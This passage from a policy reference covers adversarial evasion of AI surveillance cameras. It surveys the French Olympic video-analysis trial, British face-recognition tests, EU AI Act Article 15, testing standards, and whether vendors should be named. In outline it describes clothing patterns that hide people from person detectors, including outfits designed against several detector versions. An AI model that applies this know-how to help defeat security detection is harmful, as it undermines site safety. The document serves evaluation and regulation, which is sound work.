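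The argument for publishing is strongest for test methods and results, which buyers need to compare products. It is weaker for a working adversarial pattern, because anyone can print one immediately, while installed cameras may wait months for an update. Researchers who need the pattern to check the result can get it from the owner or the vendor under an agreement not to publish it.

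## What buyers, regulators and operators check today

Official tests of surveillance systems in use mostly measure how well the software works when nobody is trying to fool it. Recent French and British evaluations counted alerts, matches and false alarms, but were not designed to measure deliberate evasion. From December 2027 at the earliest, EU law will require some protection against adversarial patterns, mainly for systems that identify people.

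### The French trial around the 2024 Olympics

A French law of May 2023 allowed the authorities to run analysis software on live video of large events until March 2025. The Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the town of Cannes took part. The software looked for things such as dense crowds, abandoned luggage and people entering closed areas, but could not identify anyone. The official Comité d'évaluation assessed the results in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

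During the Olympics, RATP used the software on 830 cameras in 48 stations, and SNCF used it on 316 cameras. The table gives the main counts.

| Operator and task | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share false | Alerts that mattered to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, closed areas | 1,222 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| RATP, dense crowds | 305 | 41 | 12% | 1 |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
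| SNCF, abandoned objects | 102 | 168 | 62% | 21 |

Few of the correct alerts were useful. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects, 81 were for cleaning equipment. RATP passed only 14 of its 1,569 correct alerts to its security control room, and explained that the stations were already full of guards and police.

In Cannes, the software raised 37,194 alarms during the 13 days of the 2024 film festival, or about two a minute for a single officer on duty. Staff left nearly a third of them unprocessed, and none of the rest required sending anyone to the scene.

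Some operators avoided this problem by making the software less sensitive. RATP set the threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that the software raised no such alerts during the Olympics. SNCF received only five alerts for dense crowds, all of them correct. Neither result shows how many real events the software missed.

To count misses, somebody has to watch the video the software analysed and note what it failed to report. The committee repeatedly asked operators to do this on a sample of footage, but only some did, and only occasionally. The committee also wanted staff to stage intrusions, abandoned bags and fires in front of the cameras, which would have been close to the acceptance test described in the previous section, but the operators did not run these tests.

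The clearest check for misses involved two police patrols that entered a closed area at Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris. The software flagged both. The committee asked whether any others had gone there that day, and the police established that none had, so the software caught two out of two. By the formula given earlier for perfect scores, this rules out only a miss rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

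The trial did not produce a reliable miss rate for people behaving normally, so it could hardly produce one for people in adversarial clothing. The chapters on performance and cybersecurity describe no test of deliberate evasion. The security measures they list, such as encryption, firewalls and restricted access, are meant to keep out hackers.

Some failures to detect people were discovered by accident, because the software sometimes reported a bag as abandoned while its owner was beside it. It had missed the owner, who was sitting down or wearing clothes close in colour to the floor or wall. The statistics counted these alerts as false alarms about luggage, although each also involved a failure to detect a person.

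Cannes was the only operator to test gun detection. At the festival, the software missed some police officers' guns, particularly those held close to the body. It did better at the Christmas market, where it found the guns of soldiers on patrol. The cameras there were lower and the settings had improved. The committee does not say how many guns the software missed at either event.

The trial also shows why a buyer can't rely on a test done before purchase. The authorities had tested software before awarding the contract, but it performed differently in stations and streets, where camera positions, rain and poor light affected it. The interior ministry had left gun detection off the national contract's list of compulsory tasks because it knew the state of the technology. It did include detecting people who had fallen, although the supplier's software had known weaknesses. The Paris police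 dropped that task before the Games because the software confused people with objects of a similar size.

France's upper house, the Sénat, concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the technology permanently or abandoning it, and found several reasons to extend the experiment. An Assemblée nationale report on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games discusses running the experiment there. A second trial could include the staged tests the committee wanted, with some volunteers trying to avoid detection.

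### British tests of police face recognition

The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's national measurement institute, tested face recognition for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The tests covered live recognition of passers-by, later searches using recorded images, and searches that an officer starts on the spot. Both forces already knew from NIST's tests that their NEC software performed well. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they wanted to know how it performed in operational conditions.

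In 2026 the laboratory used the same method and dataset to test Apollo 4, Corsight's live facial recognition product. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Apollo 4 identified 89% of people on the watchlist and wrongly matched 0.017% of those who were not on it. At those rates, if 20,000 people walked past a camera and ten of them were on the watchlist, the software would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about three other people.

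According to *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, the laboratory designed its method to reveal any effect of ethnicity, age or gender, not to measure how many wanted people could avoid a match if they tried. Apollo 4 missed 11% of people who were not trying to evade it, and the rate would presumably be higher among people in disguise.

The laboratory has also tested the accuracy and fairness of two systems for the Home Office. The Home Office's reports are *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, which covers the software that all police forces use to search the Police National Database, and *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), which covers the software intended for a new national matching service.

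Police can also apply the results of a good test to a product it didn't cover. Essex Police said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above so that false matches would be equally rare across groups. According to Biometric Update, a campaign group pointed out that this figure came from the test of NEC's software, whereas Essex used Corsight's. Two products can give the same pair of faces different scores, so a threshold of 0.6 may be strict in one and lax in the other.

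### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers adversarial examples. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

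Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires it to resist attempts by outsiders to change what it does. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err.

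*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes natural from adversarial changes to a model's input. The French traveller whose clothes happened to match the wall is a natural change, and a jacket with a computed pattern is an adversarial one. A provider's system could handle natural changes well but adversarial ones badly.

The article sets no maximum miss rate and prescribes no test. Under it, the Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. The article does not expressly require providers to declare accuracy under attack, so a vendor might quote only the accuracy for people in ordinary clothes. Until tests are agreed, vendors and regulators could reasonably disagree about what level of protection is appropriate.

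Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists them by area, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The clearest surveillance case is remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition against a watchlist. The annex also covers software that infers people's emotions or sorts them by sensitive characteristics.

A system used in one of these areas is not necessarily high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help providers decide whether theirs is, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk for each use.

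The detector in the yard would probably not count as high-risk, because it finds people without identifying them. The same detector at a power station might, if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. Under a 2026 amendment to the Act, it is a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The same software could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on the purpose its provider states.

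The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The deadline moved because technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were not ready. As of December 2026, therefore, no surveillance vendor has to comply with Article 15 yet.

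| High-risk surveillance system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Enters the market on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Already on the market, for private users | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Already on the market, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A police force that installs face recognition in November 2027 could use it for almost three years before Article 15 applied. A private company could use the same system indefinitely without Article 15 applying, provided the design did not change significantly. It matters whether regulators treat a software update as a significant change, since an update can make an old adversarial pattern work better or worse.

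### Guidance and law in the United States and Britain

This reference takes its definitions of white-box and black-box from AI 100-2, the guidance on adversarial machine learning from the US agency NIST. The guidance classifies attacks and defences but does not set a pass mark for surveillance products. A police department could use its terms in a contract, for example to require a black-box test of a gun detector, but the department would still have to specify the attacks, the number of trials and the highest miss rate it would accept.

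Britain has been considering a law specifically on face recognition. In December 2025 the Home Office said it wanted police to use the technology much more widely, and opened a consultation on a stronger legal framework. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, judges later rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition, which limits where the force may use it. They said they had heard no developed argument that the policy was discriminatory. The case was about whether the policy was lawful, which it could be even if the software were easy to evade.

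### Standards for each kind of system

Of these tasks, only face recognition appears to have an international standard for testing attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers masks, photos and other false faces. Most such tests use cooperative people, so the standard is more useful for a gate or a phone than for a street camera.

The closest equivalent for person detection is Part 6 (2026) of the international standards series IEC 62676, *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications*. It sets out how to test and grade software that analyses video. European countries have until 30 April 2027 to adopt it as a national standard.

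The new standard grades how well systems perform basic tasks, such as classifying objects and detecting which way they move, and how well they recognise more complex events, such as loitering or an intrusion. It also grades how well they perform in difficult conditions, including darkness, bad weather, a shaking camera and partly hidden targets.

This would have helped the French operators, who each had to devise their own measures. But neither the standard's scope nor its list of tests mentions adversarial patterns or deliberate evasion, so a product could earn a high grade and still miss someone in a jacket printed with such a pattern.

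| Task | Test of ordinary performance | Test of attacks | In the AI Act's biometric category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition against a watchlist | ISO/IEC 19795 | ISO/IEC 30107-3, for false faces | Yes |
| Person and intrusion detection | IEC 62676-6 | None apparent | No |
| Weapon detection | No dedicated test in IEC 62676-6 | None apparent | No |
| Plate reading | No dedicated test in IEC 62676-6 | None apparent | No |

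The gaps are largest for systems that do not identify people. Lighter checks on these systems are reasonable for privacy, since a face match reveals more about someone than a box labelled "person", but they are harder to justify for security because an unattended site often depends on a person detector to raise the alarm.

An attack test for person detection could copy the main idea of ISO/IEC 30107-3, which is to report the misses for each kind of attack alongside the errors on genuine users. For the yard, the equivalent of those errors would be the number of false alarms a night at the same settings. A single average over all attacks would be less useful, because a system that detects everyone under a blanket but misses everyone in a patterned jacket could still score 50%.

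Testers might be able to build on IEC 62676-6, which describes playing recorded footage on a monitor in front of a camera that analyses its own video. They could add clips of people in adversarial clothing. They would first need to check the method against live trials, because filming a pattern from a screen could weaken the pattern's effect.

### Should operators name their software?

The Berlin police have not named the software behind their cameras at Kottbusser Tor, so outsiders do not know which product they would have to test. 404 Media, which interviewed the shirt's designer, Simon Weckert, cites no official test of the system. Weckert and other critics object that this secrecy prevents the public from checking what the cameras can do.

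The usual argument for secrecy is that naming the software helps attackers, and the clothing trials partly support it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, an outfit that nearly always worked against a standard detector seldom worked against a specially trained version. An intruder who did not know which version a site used might well choose the wrong outfit.

But in the same trial, an outfit designed against several versions at once hid its wearer from both detectors in most frames. An attacker who can guess the likely versions may therefore not need to know exactly which one the police use. Guessing may not be hard, because 404 Media reports that many such cameras run some variant of the public YOLO detectors.

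French and British authorities disclose more. The French committee named both suppliers, Wintics and Videtics, and published error counts for each task. British police publish the name and version of the face recognition software they have tested. Neither country has published the models themselves, which an attacker would need for a white-box attack.

In the Essex case, campaigners found that the police had made the mistake of taking their threshold from a test of another product. They could discover this only because the threshold, the test and the name of the product in use were all public.

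Confidential testing could give each side much of what it wants. An independent laboratory would receive the complete product at its real settings and run trials that included deliberate evasion. It would send the operator and the vendor the full results, with footage of each failure. After giving them time to fix the worst problems, the laboratory would publish the product's name and version, the number of trials, and the miss rates for broad kinds of attack. It would keep the patterns and the exact settings confidential.

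Test reports that name the products but not all the attacks would let buyers compare products without giving intruders a list of patterns that work. Each practice has a precedent. The National Physical Laboratory names the products it tests, and NIST named only three of the nine kinds of attack in its test of software that detects false faces.

Weckert could submit his shirt to such a laboratory, but the laboratory shouldn't tell him whether it worked. If it gave every designer an individual answer, an attacker could keep submitting shirts until one fooled the cameras. Publishing one combined result for 20 or 30 garments would avoid most of this problem and still show the public whether such clothes work.

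The British experience is mildly encouraging for critics who might doubt a laboratory paid by the police or the government. Hours after the Home Office announced plans to expand face recognition, it released a National Physical Laboratory report showing that police software was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups in its search results. An operator can still avoid an embarrassing result by never commissioning the test. To prevent this, governments could make an evasion test a condition of buying the system and require another after each major update.
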